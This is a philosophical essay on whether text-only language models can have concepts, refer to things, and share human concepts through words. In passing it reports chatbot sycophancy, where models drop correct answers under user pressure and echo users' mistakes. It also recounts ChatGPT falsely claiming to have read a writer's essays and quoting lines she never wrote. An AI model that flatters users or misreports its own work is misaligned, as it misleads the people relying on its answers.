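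A blind zoologist who learns about elephants from books and colleagues does not know how they look to sighted people, but she may know far more about them than a child who has seen one at the zoo. Elephants have bones, habits and ancestors, which people can study and describe to one another. The experience of red, by contrast, seems to have little to it besides what it is like, so if words cannot convey that, they leave out much of what there is to know. Ball's argument therefore matters a great deal for concepts of experiences, but the limited claim holds for metals and animals whether or not he is right.

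Shape falls in between, because people can both see and feel it. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would know which was which by looking if they gained sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes a study of five children and teenagers who could see very little before medical treatment. Afterwards, they could tell objects apart by sight, but could not match what they saw with what they had felt. Before treatment they lacked one way of recognising shapes, but it would be odd to say that they had no concept of them.

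These cases provide less support for the general claim. A thinker who had learned everything from words would know about fur, weight, warmth and shape only in the way that people born blind know about colour. She might learn that fur keeps animals warm and that stones are heavier than feathers, as blind people learn that stop signs are all one colour. But blind people who hear that a colour is something one can see can compare seeing with hearing and touch, whereas she would have no sense of her own to compare it with.

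## Whether a machine that only handles text can have concepts at all

A language model trained only on text is the closest real example of a thinker whose knowledge comes entirely from words. Before asking how well it understands fur or stones, we must first ask whether anything in it is about fur or stones rather than the words "fur" and "stone".

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether a machine that handles only text can have concepts. He considered two systems that would not see or touch anything. One was a chatbot that Babylon Health, a London company, seemed to be planning, which would let patients describe their symptoms in their own words. The other was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had recently trained on hundreds of billions of words to predict the next word. Butlin argued that a medical chatbot could share human concepts,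 because people can pass concepts to machines through words. He thought GPT-3 could not, because nothing in it represents anything outside language.

### What the machine is for

Like Millikan, Butlin thinks that to represent something is to have a certain function. The sentence "My skin is red" has the function of conveying that the speaker's skin is red. It can do this only when the speaker's skin is red, so it is true only then. Parts of a machine can have such functions too, and Butlin thinks they get them from the purpose of the whole machine. A machine meant to achieve something will do better if some of its internal states vary with the conditions that matter for success, and these states represent those conditions.

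A medical triage chatbot is meant to work out what is probably wrong with a patient and recommend what to do. Suppose a patient writes that she came back from the tropics with itchy red spots on her calf. The chatbot needs a record of the rash and the trip to choose its next question and its advice. If the record is wrong, the advice probably will be too. So something in the chatbot has the function of keeping track of rashes, although the chatbot has never encountered one.

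GPT-3 only has to predict the next word. If the next statement in an article about a rash is false, GPT-3 succeeds by predicting that false statement. Butlin concludes that GPT-3 needs to track which words have appeared, in what order, and which words tend to follow them. It can therefore represent the word "rash", but not rashes themselves.

However, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, without any accompanying text to help it. This might suggest that it knows facts about the world. Butlin considers why GPT-3 might answer "Richard I" when asked who was king of England immediately before John. It might represent that John succeeded Richard, or it might represent that sentences saying so are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because he would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. But it could repeat them under either explanation.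 A novelist who knows the facts will still write mistakes for an ignorant character, and a system that predicts what people write should predict their mistakes whether or not it also stores the truth.

Butlin thinks that using GPT-3 to answer questions doesn't give it a proper function beyond language. On his account, a thing's proper function is the performance that its maker had in mind and that shaped how the thing turned out. He calls other uses expedient functions. For example, someone can open a paint tin with a screwdriver, but that use doesn't explain the screwdriver's shape. Since GPT-3's makers trained it only to predict text, Butlin thinks that answering questions is merely an expedient function and cannot give GPT-3's internal states any content.

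This answers the point about use, but another objection remains. A frog's visual system exists because it helped earlier frogs survive and reproduce, and it did so by tracking flies. Similarly, the best way to predict text might be to track some of the things the text is about. Butlin's own principle, that a system represents whatever it needs to track to succeed, allows for this. In their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn that even if training rewarded only prediction, we can't infer that the system does nothing but predict words.

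Researchers trained a small model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had been flipped, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model had learned to track the board, although it was trained only to predict the next move. Later work suggests that it did so with a large collection of partial and sometimes conflicting rules. Othello is also an unusually favourable case because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a patient's description doesn't determine whether she has a rash.

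### Free recombination

A thermostat has a part whose function is to track temperature, but few people would say it has the concept of temperature. Butlin therefore adds a second requirement, which Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint. If a thinker who has concepts can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green, she must also be able to think that her skin is green and that the plant is red.

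The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way of meeting this requirement. An animal that can register a green fruit and a blue insect may also be able to register a blue fruit, but only when it sees one, and even then it may be unable to do anything useful with the information. Such an animal meets the requirement only in the weaker way. To meet it in the stronger way, a thinker must be able to form new combinations without being prompted by anything in front of her.

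Butlin expects good medical chatbots to do this. If a patient mentions a rash, the chatbot may hypothesize that she has shingles, though she has not mentioned shingles, and choose questions to test the hypothesis. It must also connect swelling with ankles, abdomens and anything else that swells, and use what it has stored about swelling in each case. Butlin is predicting how engineers would build such systems, since no chatbot of this kind was available at the time of writing.

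Later experiments partly support him. Millière and Buckner describe tests that leave certain combinations out of a network's training. For example, a word may appear only as the subject of a sentence during training and then be tested as an object. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, handle familiar words in new positions almost perfectly. At first they failed almost completely with new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested phrases, but they improved significantly when researchers removed misleading patterns from the training data. Other researchers found that language models use internal tags to track which property belongs to which thing. A chatbot would need something like this to distinguish a swollen ankle and a bruised wrist from a bruised ankle and a swollen wrist.

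These abilities may still fall short of human ones. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the concept-like features researchers have found inside language models lack much of the structure of human concepts, which form hierarchies and combine to handle new cases. Recombination also doesn't answer Butlin's objection to GPT-3, because a model that writes a sensible sentence about a blue ankle may only have combined words in a new way.

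### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with a different argument. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself.

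Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be exposed when the castaway asked for something such as instructions for building a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore suppose that the castaways never notice the octopus. Most people will still feel that it doesn't mean anything by "coconut", since the octopus's mastery of the signals would not help it recognise a coconut that floated past.

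Bender and Koller take the meaning of an expression to be its relation to what a speaker is trying to communicate, and they think nobody could work out this relation from the signals alone. Their objection is therefore about what the octopus learns from, whereas Butlin's is about what a system's function is. Suppose the castaways started throwing the octopus a fish whenever its advice helped them to find food. Apart from the fish, it would still receive only signals, so Bender and Koller would have the same reason to deny that it understands. But on Butlin's view, some of its internal states could acquire the function of tracking coconuts.

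*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* develops the point about communication. People can use the same expression to say different things, so what a speaker means by it depends on her intentions. The paper holds that language models lack these intentions, partly because text gives them no information about the things words stand for. But Butlin's critics dispute this claim about text, so an argument that relies on it does not answer them. The argument is also about what a model's sentences mean, and a system could have concepts without meaning anything by the sentences it produces.

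### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, an AI researcher, think the octopus argument assumes too much. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that a word usually doesn't get its meaning from what it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such thing could exist. They also understand "postage stamp", though nobody has considered everything that could be one. A country might make its stamps of glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. A stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, the concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

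A model could learn such relations from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity causes. They conclude that a model's training data and training task don't show whether it has concepts, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what coconuts look like, but people who don't know that water is H<sub>2</sub>O also lack part of the concept of water.

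Millikan would say that Piantadosi and Hill describe a conception, which on her view doesn't determine what a concept is about. Bing and Bang have matching memories but are thinking of different men, and the idea of phlogiston was richly connected to other ideas but wasn't a concept of anything. Conceptual role theory may explain why the word "phlogiston" was meaningful, but not how a concept of molybdenum comes to be about molybdenum.

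Millière and Buckner mention further difficulties. If every relation matters, any new belief about letters would slightly change the meaning of "stamp". The philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory also includes a concept's connections to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any ordinary sense.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that relations among words cannot determine what the words are about. Suppose two communities live in such different worlds that they share no concepts, but by coincidence their languages have the same number of words, and those words follow one another in the same patterns. If the communities also chose the same sounds for their words, their texts would have the same statistics. A model trained on one community's texts would have no information about which world the words described. Nissani infers that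 language models cannot understand anything they write.

Two such worlds probably couldn't produce matching texts, since the patterns would have to coincide across an entire language. Even if they could, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Putnam and his double on Twin Earth have the same things in their heads but refer to different trees. Nissani shows that a model's internal relations don't fix what its words are about. The model's history might still fix this, because its texts came from only one of the two worlds.

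### Training that rewards true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state of a system is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and it must have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, because it carried that information. These conditions are close to Millikan's, so the argument bears on whether a text-only machine could have concepts on her theory.

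They think language models easily meet the first condition. People who wrote about uranium had dealt with it, or with others who had, so their writing carries information about it. Most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any and know of it through a chain of testimony, to which a language model adds one more link.

The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Butlin that predicting the next word seems to give a model's states the wrong kind of function. But developers usually fine-tune a model afterwards, training it further for a particular purpose. In one common method, people compare several of its answers to the same request and rank them by how true, helpful and harmless they are. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and developers then adjust the model to produce answers with higher predicted rankings.

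Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on what uranium is like. So if an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière say it has acquired the function of carrying information about the world. When the model then gives a false answer, one of its states may have failed to perform that function. GPT-3, by contrast, succeeded when it predicted a false sentence that people often write.

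An obvious weakness is that people can reward only answers they believe are true. A state that tracked what raters believe would earn as much reward as one that tracked the facts, and more whenever the raters were wrong. This worry is serious when raters are ignorant or easy to flatter, but less so when they know the subject or look up the answers. Similarly, a student who studies only to please her chemistry examiner still mostly learns chemistry, because the examiner knows the subject.

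Another worry is that raters can check answers on only a few subjects, and perhaps nobody ever rated an answer about African dormice. Millikan's account of functions may help, because it allows a mechanism with a general function to acquire a more specific one. A duckling's imprinting mechanism, for example, acquires the function of tracking its particular mother. If fine-tuning strengthens a general mechanism for keeping facts about a named thing together and using them to answer truthfully, that mechanism could have the function of tracking dormice when the name comes up. But training might instead strengthen many separate habits, each suited to certain questions, and then the function might not extend to dormice. Which happens is an empirical question.

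Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that sensory data would not supply what language models lack. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of such recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have plenty of sensory data, but it would only have learned to predict recordings. They apply the same argument to CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and conclude that it is a worse candidate for representing the world than a text-only model trained on human feedback. Harnad would disagree, because he thinks a system that can pick out horses in pictures has taken a first step that the text-only model has not.

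*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of connection with the world achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that the model's states represent things, as some cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is. Wojciech Kryszak objected in a comment on their blog post that engineers also adjust simple industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks representing something is enough to have a concept of it. Butlin can answer that the controller cannot recombine its representations, whereas a chatbot may be able to.

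### Which machines Butlin's argument still excludes

When Butlin wrote, language models and chatbots seemed to be different kinds of system. Most chatbots are now language models that developers have trained further, so Butlin's argument against GPT-3 applies mainly to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Few people use base models directly, because they continue a text instead of reliably following instructions.

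| System | What training rewards | Does the argument against GPT-3 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicting text | Yes, unless prediction requires tracking things |
| Image and caption matcher | Correct pairs | Yes, on the same reasoning |
| Chatbot trained on human feedback | Answers that people rate highly | No, so far as ratings depend on the facts |
| Model trained on checkable tasks | Correct solutions and working programs | Not for numbers and programs; unclear for rashes |
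| Robot model trained on its actions | Actions that succeed | No |

Whether even a base model can have functions that concern the world depends on where functions come from. If they come from what training rewarded, its only function is to predict text. But Butlin's definition of a proper function refers to what the maker intended. Developers now usually build a base model to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks, and this may influence how they design it. If those intentions are enough, the base model could have functions that concern the world.

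Developers also train models on math and programming problems whose results a computer can check. If a program crashes, the model loses its reward however convincing the program looks to a person, so the worry about pleasing raters largely disappears. This training is good evidence that a model's states can have the function of tracking what a program does. It is much weaker evidence that other states track rashes, dormice and the other things the model writes about, because success on these problems doesn't depend on them.

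Many models now accept images. On Butlin's argument, this makes no difference by itself, because a model could learn to predict images as GPT-3 learned to predict words. The model would have to get something right about what the images show. Connecting a model to a robot body also makes no difference by itself. In SayCan, a 2022 project, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures did not change the language model, so they gave it no new functions. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these on images, instructions and movements together, so at least some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

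Many products also let a model search the web, run programs or consult stored notes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against confusing a model with the product built around it. If a hospital connected a language model to patients' records and a booking system, the whole system would have the function of getting patients the right care. The model wouldn't necessarily have this function if nobody trained or chose it for the task. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the model or the whole system would then represent a patient's rash. Butlin's triage chatbot was a whole system, so his argument could allow that the hospital's system represents rashes while denying that the model does.

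### How one could tell

About half of the language technology researchers in a 2022 survey, mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Part of the disagreement is about what would count as evidence. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a set of questions right. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. Many people would still say that the second system understands falling better. Only the second can answer a question about a time that isn't in the table.

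GPT-3's trivia score has the same limitation, since a high score doesn't show how the model got its answers. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner illustrate one way to do this with sentences that begin "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are". Researchers check whether they can tell from the model's internal activity that the subject is plural. Then they erase or change that information and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb. If the model chooses the wrong verb without this interference, they check whether its internal state had wrongly marked the subject as singular, and whether correcting that state corrects the verb.

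The second step matters because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, information may be present in a model without the model using it. Even all three steps together cannot show what a state has the function of tracking. Chen and colleagues treat a system's history as an optional further requirement. They describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Sessions with a different, very similar Alex would have left it in the same state, yet one may want to say that it understands only the Alex it has met. On Millikan's theory, history is essential, because it determines which Alex the therapist's concept is of.

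To test whether a medical chatbot has a concept of rashes, researchers could look for an internal state that appears when patients have rashes, whether the patients write "rash" or "my arm has come out in spots". They could change that state and see whether the chatbot's advice changes. They could also check what happens when a patient says that the red mark was only ink and has washed off. If the state disappears while the conversation is still full of talk about rashes, it isn't simply responding to the word. A sceptic could object that the state still tracks only what people write about their skin. But a frog gets all its information about flies from its retina, and that doesn't mean it tracks only patterns on its retina. Tracking flies explains why it gets fed. Likewise, if the developers trained the chatbot to give advice that suits patients' actual conditions, tracking rashes explains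 its success.

These tests might also reveal something that doesn't match any human concept. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on applying methods from research on animals, infants and people with brain injuries, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural thinker. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may categorize things differently from people, even though people wrote the texts they learned from. A medical chatbot might group some rashes with sunburn and insect bites because they call for the same advice. Its internal state would then track something real about patients and guide its recommendations, but its concept might not be the one people express by the word "rash".

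## Whether a machine can share human concepts through words

If a medical chatbot groups some rashes with sunburn and insect bites, its concept may not be the one people express by "rash". In the second half of his paper, Butlin assumes that a chatbot has concepts of some kind and argues that many would be human concepts, because it uses human words. He counts two thinkers as sharing a concept if their concepts have the same reference. A chatbot and a patient share the concept of a rash if both are thinking about rashes, even if they think about them very differently.

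Butlin's main premise is social externalism, the view that a word can settle what a person's concept refers to. He takes one explanation of how this happens from Putnam and Burge, another from the Schroeters, and a third from Fodor and Millikan, and argues that each also applies to chatbots.

### Corrected about a tattoo

According to Putnam and Burge, people who know little about something can share the experts' concept of it by deferring to them. Butlin proposes a practical test of such deference. When a chatbot learns that experts do not apply a word to something, it must stop applying both the word and the associated concept to it.

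In Butlin's example, a chatbot stores the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin. A user has a rash from drawing on herself with a marker pen. The chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo, the user corrects it, and it changes how it uses the word. Butlin thinks we would then have reason to say that the chatbot has the concept of a tattoo. He expects engineers to update its technical medical vocabulary separately, so for some concepts the chatbot might itself be one of the experts.

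Current chatbots can easily correct their usage as the example describes, but the correction lasts only until the conversation ends unless the product saves it or the developer uses it in training. This may not matter much, since Burge's patient would have had the concept of arthritis even if he had died before his doctor could correct him.

A more serious problem is that a chatbot may also give way to people who are wrong. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe research in which chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, and repeated users' mistaken assumptions. AI researchers call this sycophancy and trace it partly to training that rewards answers people like. If a chatbot would just as readily agree that a birthmark is a tattoo, it is following the user rather than the community. To test for deference, researchers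 would have to give a chatbot both right and wrong corrections, and see whether it accepts corrections from a dermatologist more readily than from a stubborn customer.

A sycophantic chatbot might still keep the ordinary concept of a tattoo. An employee who agrees with her boss that whales are fish may not have changed her mind about whales. Likewise, a chatbot that agrees with one user still has the information about tattoos that it got from thousands of writers, and will use it with the next user.

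### Shingles on the skin and on the roof

The Schroeters' theory requires only that a hearer takes other people's word to be about the same thing as her own, so it does not require experts. Butlin mentions learning that there is an architectural genre called "prairie style". Hearing the phrase gave him a concept that automatically referred to whatever the phrase refers to. Similarly, he expects a medical chatbot to take a patient's word "shingles" to be about the disease it has information on, unless something in the conversation suggests otherwise.

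To do this, the chatbot must combine what the patient says with what it has stored, without first checking that both concern the same disease. It must also notice exceptions, such as when a patient says he hurt his back replacing shingles and means roof tiles, not the viral infection.

Chatbots now routinely recognize when different words concern the same thing, and separate different meanings of the same word. If a woman with shingles says she is about to visit a pregnant friend who has never had chickenpox, a chatbot can warn her that she might infect the friend, since the same virus causes both diseases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, doubt that a model can separate two meanings of one word. They point out that a model first turns text into numbered fragments, and "bat" gets the same numbers whether it means the animal or the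 thing cricketers use. But this is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, older systems represented "bank" the same way in every sentence, whereas a transformer repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding words, so it can represent "bank" differently in sentences about rivers and money.

It is less clear whether this meets the Schroeters' condition. On their account, it must seem to the thinker that two uses of a word are guaranteed to be about the same thing. If things can seem a certain way only to a conscious being, a chatbot may fail this test. If it is enough to combine information without a further premise, chatbots seem to pass. Millikan's account of knowing what one is thinking of supports the easier test, because she holds that a thinker treats two thoughts as being about the same thing by using them together.

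### Other people's headaches

To illustrate the route he finds in Fodor and Millikan, Butlin imagines a person who learns that curlews are nearby only because a friend mentions hearing them. Her thoughts about curlews still respond to curlews, by way of her friend. A chatbot could likewise have an internal symbol that becomes active when patients say they have headaches. Patients who say this are usually telling the truth, so the symbol would be active mostly when someone had a headache. Butlin concludes that it would refer to headaches. Some patients lie or exaggerate, but people also make mistakes when they identify things for themselves.

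Headaches are a good example because nobody can see another person's headache. A doctor, like the chatbot, has to rely mainly on what the patient tells her, so the chatbot is at little disadvantage, except that the doctor has probably had headaches herself. The doctor would have a bigger advantage with a rash, because she could look at it.

The machine needs a state that responds to headaches however patients describe them, even as "a splitting skull", and that stays inactive when someone calls his tax return a headache. Current chatbots' answers suggest that they can tell these cases apart, but we cannot tell from the answers alone whether a single internal state is responsible, or what that state is for.

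### What Butlin takes from Millikan

Butlin quotes Millikan's statement that a person can have a substance concept entirely through language. He also groups her with Fodor as thinking that a concept's reference depends on what the thinker uses it to track. The way he applies this view to headaches fits Fodor better, because Millikan thinks a concept is about what it is supposed to track, which may not be what it usually responds to.

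On Millikan's theory, the chatbot's symbol must have the function of collecting information about headaches, and being active when patients have them is not enough. To meet this requirement, Butlin can use the argument from the first half of his paper that a chatbot designed to advise patients would contain states with the function of tracking their symptoms. But if that argument failed, the third route could not replace it. Millikan also holds that functions depend on a history of selection or a maker's purpose, and Butlin could only predict that a chatbot nobody had yet built would have the right history.

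"Headache" is also an awkward example for Millikan's theory of substance concepts, and shingles would have suited it better. Because one virus causes shingles, what doctors learn from one case holds for others. Headaches have many causes, so a treatment that helps with migraine may be useless against a headache from a brain tumour.

A more serious difficulty is that Millikan's examples support only the limited claim. The newspaper reader who learns of molybdenum has handled other metals, whereas Butlin's chatbot has never perceived anything. Unless engineers built in some concepts, it would have to get them all from text, as the general claim says a thinker could.

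Butlin's other two routes have the same gap. Burge's patient is wrong about arthritis, but he knows what pain is and where his thigh is. Putnam cannot tell an elm from a beech, but he has seen trees. Someone hearing of prairie style for the first time has been inside houses. Butlin treats a chatbot's lack of perception as one more kind of incomplete understanding, which social externalists already tolerate. But social externalists have shown that a person can rely on other speakers for a few concepts while understanding most of the rest in the ordinary way, and a chatbot would be relying on other speakers for all of its concepts.

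Butlin could reply that text provides substance templates too. If a chatbot has learned from medical writing that diseases have causes, symptoms and treatments, it can ask, when told of a new disease, how people catch it and how long they take to recover. It would be using its template for diseases much as the reader who hears of African dormice uses hers for animals. It would then have the word, the template and the grammar that Millikan requires. This is a reasonable extension of her theory, but she did not argue for it, and she explains how people come to grasp templates by appealing to evolution and experience.

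We can therefore conclude only that if a machine has suitable templates, and has states that recombine freely and have the function of tracking things in the world, it does not need to perceive shingles to think about the disease, because the word can connect it with the disease. Butlin's three routes do not show that a machine limited to text can meet those conditions. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified the view of language models that he defended in 2021.

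### Kicking without legs

Even if a chatbot's concept of headaches refers to headaches, its conception of them would be very unusual. The chatbot might know more about their causes than most doctors do, without ever having felt anything. Philosophers usually discuss the reverse case, in which someone has ordinary experience but mistaken beliefs. Burge, for example, imagined a man who knows sofas when he sees them but suspects they are religious objects. A concept empiricist could accept that this man has the concept of a sofa and still deny that the chatbot has the concept of a headache.

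Butlin thinks this objection depends on whether a chatbot can have concepts such as pain and red. If it can, he sees no good reason to deny it the concepts of arthritis and rashes. He uses Ball's argument that there are no phenomenal concepts but does not rely on it entirely. If Ball is wrong, English speakers have a second concept of red that does not depend on having seen it, and Butlin thinks this would be enough to understand "rashes are typically red". Jackson's colour scientist could understand that sentence in her black-and-white room.

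Butlin also considers the view that people's concepts depend on their bodies. When people read the word "kick", brain areas that control the legs become active, which might suggest that nobody could have the concept of kicking without being able to kick. But he points out that Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, could certainly understand "Smith kicked the winning penalty".

Butlin grants that Clark's conception may be much closer to other people's than a chatbot's would be, since Clark has moved his arms and seen other people kick. But he argues that a chatbot's conception would still overlap considerably with a human one, and that a difference in conception does not generally prevent understanding. Millikan would go further, since she thinks two people can share a concept even if their conceptions do not overlap at all. However, she also requires a template, which limits how strange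 a conception can be. For example, a chatbot that asked how much a headache weighed would have the wrong template.

Using a word to refer to the same thing people do does not guarantee good judgment about that thing either. A chatbot could refer to pain when it uses the word "pain" and still misjudge how much an injury hurts, as people born unable to feel pain tend to do when they read about an injury.

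Two speakers can also misunderstand each other while thinking of the same thing. In an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, two people watch a man on television without realising that they also see him on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks she means the man on the train. Butlin expects such misunderstandings mainly with words such as "he", which a hearer has to interpret. When someone says that beech trees are native to Britain, the hearer simply draws conclusions about beeches. Butlin sees no reason why this should be harder for chatbots than for people.

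### Luke and the ants

Other philosophers have focused on the words a machine produces, leaving aside whether it has concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke texts the same sentence to someone after reading it in a one-line article, his only source of information about Giuseppe Peano. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano even though the only thing he believes about him fits Gödel.

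Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the word. Luke got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano, as in Kripke's theory. A language model trained on the same article got the name from the same people. The symbols it receives already have a history that connects them with things, so the fact that it receives only symbols does not show that its words cannot refer.

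The model's use of the name continues that history only if the model belongs to the community of people who use it. To belong, it may have to intend to use the name as they do. That intention cannot be very sophisticated, since small children use names successfully without being able to think about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that models have even this simple intention, but they find the arguments that models lack it unconvincing.

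They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and to make remarks about Peano. They expect most people to agree that his words refer.

If Izzy is possible, he is an example of the general claim, but it is hard to know what would happen to a real child in his position. He also has a human brain, with whatever templates evolution has given it, and he wants to get out. Both facts may influence people who accept that he is talking about Peano, but neither would apply to a language model.

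History alone may not settle what a word refers to, even for people. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that wherever people have used the word "water" for water, oxygen was present too, because water contains it. The history of the word therefore leads back to oxygen as much as to water. Saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples, does not help much, because chemists also ask for a glass of water or a warm water bath. Kripke can appeal to speakers' intentions to settle the reference, but a defender of machine reference may not want to.

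Millikan's theory offers another answer to Ostertag. People have kept using the word "water" because it helps them pass on information about water, such as that it puts out fires, and much of this information is false of oxygen. This answer does not depend on whether language models have intentions, but it does depend on what the word is for as well as where it came from.

### Whether words refer or people do

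Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument works for names like "Peano" and perhaps for words like "water", but not for most words. They say the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to ways in which people organise their thoughts, rather than to a thing in the world. "Here" refers to where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. They add that models do not process whole words. For example, the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of referring to anything.

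The point about "here" is good, but it applies to only a few words. The point about "democracy" depends on a prior disagreement over whether Millikan's theory can cover democracy, since Roloff uses it as an example of something the theory can cover. The division of words into fragments seems less important. People also hear words as sequences of sounds that refer to nothing by themselves, yet the whole words still refer.

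Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection is that people refer by using words, but words themselves never refer. A word is more like an instruction to a mind for assembling a thought. They argue that Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same information, and that she treats them differently only because she supposes Luke was trying to tell her something. But if she mistook his message for a fault in her phone, Luke would still have said something false about Peano.

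They also ask whether a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical importance, however fluent it became. They think the answer is obvious, and presumably they mean no. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because nothing in the history of those trails leads back to Peano.

Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to call a chatbot's statements false. If a chatbot writes that Peano taught in Bologna, when he taught in Turin, the mistake should not exist only in the reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest that the sentence is about Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. This gives Mandelkern and Linzen much of what they wanted, because a sentence that is about Peano and false because of where he taught already has an important connection with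 the world.

### A bat, a test and a credit score

Hattiangadi and Schoubye take a harder line, since they think a machine's words mean nothing without intentions behind them. In one of their examples, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. If most people would still judge her statement false, her intention must have settled what she said. A machine has no such intention, so nothing settles what it means when it writes "bat". On their view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

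By contrast, Stone and Stojnić argue that words can mean something the speaker did not have in mind. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test on a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. They conclude that sentences need little in order to have meaning, and that a chatbot's sentences can have it even if the chatbot has no mind.

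The doctor's message does not quite show this, since he did intend the words to mean something to his child. Stone and Stojnić have a better argument from the way people criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays. It told her it had read every word, then quoted lines she had never written. These statements were false, which a meaningless string of letters cannot be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the statements were false only on the most natural reading, but that seems a weak description of what went wrong.

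Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that a theory developed for human speakers should also apply to machines. Cappelen and Dever reject that assumption in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021). They think externalists have built peculiarities of human speakers into their theories, possibly including Kripke's requirement of an intention. They propose that a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Most of the information a model has stored under the name "Peano" would then be about Peano if he was its main source, even if some of it is false.

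This closely resembles Millikan's view that Bing is thinking of Tweedledee because his information came from Tweedledee. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, although millions of men are called Muhammad, if most of the text using that name came from the life of the boxer Muhammad Ali, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A model that uses context to distinguish people with the same name could avoid this mistake, as the daughter does with her brother John and her dentist John.

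Their other, more serious objection is that few things represent their causes. The sun is the main cause of a sunburn, but the sunburn is not about the sun. Cappelen and Dever therefore have to explain why what a model stores counts as information about Peano and not just as an effect he had. Millikan would say that it has the function of carrying that information, but whether it does depends again on what training selected.

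### A word with a family history

Grindrod thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory to language models. Butlin and others use theories of how mental states come to be about things, and Grindrod doubts that language models meet their conditions. He agrees with Butlin about text prediction, but he finds it odd that training on human feedback, a minor stage, should determine whether a model has meaning, when most of the model's ability comes from learning to predict text.

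However, the size of a training stage does not settle this. Cutting a key takes a locksmith little work compared with making the blank, but only the cutting gives the key the function of opening a particular door. Training on problems with checkable answers has also become a much larger part of model development since Grindrod wrote.

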